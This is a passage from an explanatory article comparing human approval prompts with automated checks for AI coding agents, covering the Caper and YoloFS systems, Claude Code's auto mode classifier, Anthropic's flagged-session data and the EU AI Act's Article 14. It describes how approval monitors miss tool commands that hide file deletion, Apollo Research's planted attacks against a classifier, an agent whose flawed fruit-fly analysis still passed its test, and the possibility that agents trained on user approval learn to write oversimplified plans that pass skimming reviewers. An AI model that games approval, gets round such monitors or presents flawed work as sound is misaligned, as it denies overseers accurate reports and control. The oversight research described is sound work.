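The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the code inside the tool differs. An approver that sees only the text therefore cannot tell the two apart. TS-Guard, a model that judges the text, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the twins, for a *d′* of zero. Caper blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins, for a *d′* of about 3.3.

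The researchers also gave the same approver model different kinds of information.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third row is closest to what a person does when judging a plan. The model read the files that the command referred to and predicted what would happen. This prevented about as much harm as observing the effects, but the predictions remained uncertain, and the model also blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects removed most of that uncertainty.

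Who judges the effects also matters. A rival system, YoloFS, shows the agent what changed after each command and lets it undo the changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Claude Code's auto mode let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. But the researchers had designed these tasks to hide the danger from anyone reading the text. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks designed by other researchers, the gap was smaller: 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. Auto mode's classifier and the agent both ran on other companies' models in these tests, so Claude Code users may get different results. Each system also attempted each task only once.

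Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, and people might not use the report as well as the model did. In one task, the user asked for a database migration (a change to how the database stores its data), and the tool also deleted three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model concluded that data had been lost. A person would have to make the same inference. When the researchers substituted a weaker model, the report reduced that model's blocking of harmless twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. This suggests that evidence helps most when the reviewer can interpret it.

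A trial run also shows only what happens during that run. A program can behave differently the next time, and some harm comes later, as it does on the file server. Network access has to stay off or go through a stand-in, because a message can't be recalled once it has left the container.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default also compared real sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

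Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Automatic checking may well have prevented some of this harm, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

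Suppose that 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions end in serious harm, whichever mode the user chooses. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto-mode sessions involve production systems, the overall rates are:

manual: 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1% ≈ 6.3%

auto mode: 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% ≈ 2.4%

This reproduces the reported gap even though the mode makes no difference. Differences between users could also produce it, because people who switched to auto mode early may have been more experienced, given the agent clearer instructions or kept better backups.

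Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. If each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are again 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer only because its sessions triggered more flags for minor things.

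Some differences could instead hide a benefit of auto mode. Auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, so each session has more chances to go wrong. If auto-mode sessions were longer, the gap per hour of work would be larger than the gap per session.

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared or whether it adjusted for differences in users or tasks. It also doesn't say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions had produced a prompt. Many users have rules that let commands run without one, and people can't catch a command they never see. The figures therefore compare two ways of using Claude Code and can't isolate how well people read prompts.

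Randomly assigning willing users to a mode would be the best test. The change of default on 14 August may offer a weaker test, because it moved many users to auto mode at a time they hadn't chosen. Comparing all of these users' sessions, flagged or not, from just before and just after that date would avoid much of the bias that comes from different people choosing each mode.

### Replace the reviewer or support the reviewer?

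Anthropic would replace most action prompts with automated checks. Its classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did, and didn't get worse during long sessions. Companies can also improve a classifier after finding its mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The main change was to give it more information about the environment it was protecting, which also helps people who lack context.

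Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the people who oversee agents. They argue that long use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and skills that oversight requires. Some of their proposals change the interface, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or by showing related changes together for review. Others change the job, by giving reviewers regular breaks and practice at doing the work without AI, and by choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The last proposal addresses cases where an employee accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people.

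They also worry that if developers train agents on whether users approve their work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a working product.

Passi and Singh take a similar position in their primer for Data & Society, a research institute. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can observe its work and have real control over it. In the systems they examined, builders paid more attention to intervention than to knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and trace how the agent produced it. They also want employers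 to decide who may stop an agent or demand a rerun, and to give those people the time and training to do it.

Their fieldwork includes an error that automated checks for dangerous commands would probably miss, because an agent could make it without doing anything destructive or unauthorised. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the group average, so the result passed the test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

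Supporting reviewers has drawbacks too. Detailed monitoring of how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. They leave it to future research to test their proposals as a package.

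Their reply to critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines is that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would be impossible. Their reply to critics who expect better tools to solve the problem is more convincing. They agree that tools help, but point out that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

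The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies and Anthropic keeps human review for high-stakes changes. They differ mainly over how automated checks will affect the people who still review those changes. These reviewers will have fewer interruptions and perhaps more attention for each decision, but they will also get less practice and a larger share of hard cases. Measuring how many routine commands a classifier blocks doesn't show whether they will review better or worse as a result.

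For now, automation is easiest to justify for commands whose harm a program can detect from their effects. Judging whether the agent used a sound method or understood what the user wanted depends more on the user's knowledge. People's limited time is therefore better spent approving plans and reviewing results than answering routine action prompts.

### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

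- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the amended *Article 113* sets the start date at 2 August 2028. High-risk systems would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but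 not one that frees space on an ordinary company's file server.

Article 14's description of automation bias is broad enough to cover much of what researchers call complacency, since someone who skips a check is relying too much on the system. It fits habituation less well, because a user who no longer pays attention to a familiar dialog box may not particularly trust the agent's output. The description doesn't cover a reviewer who distrusts the agent, studies everything on the screen and still lacks the decisive fact.

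Awareness is also a weak remedy for the bias. In the process-control training, telling people about possible failures worked less well than letting them experience some, so a provider that tries to meet the awareness duty with a warning notice may do little to reduce the bias.

Both employers and providers influence the problem. An employee who has to answer 200 prompts before lunch may understand automation bias and still have no time to check each one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

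Article 14 also requires enabling people to understand a system's limitations and interpret its output, which could mean giving them better evidence or a preview. Its general duty of effective oversight could cover failures unrelated to bias, but the article doesn't say how many errors an effective overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle the effective oversight requirement.

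The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, defines effective oversight as human involvement that measurably improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that standard, a provider or employer would have to test reviewers on known faults and on harmless cases, with the information and time they have at work. The administrator could pass every test of awareness of automation bias and still approve the deletion, because someone can understand that bias without knowing when the archive is emptied.
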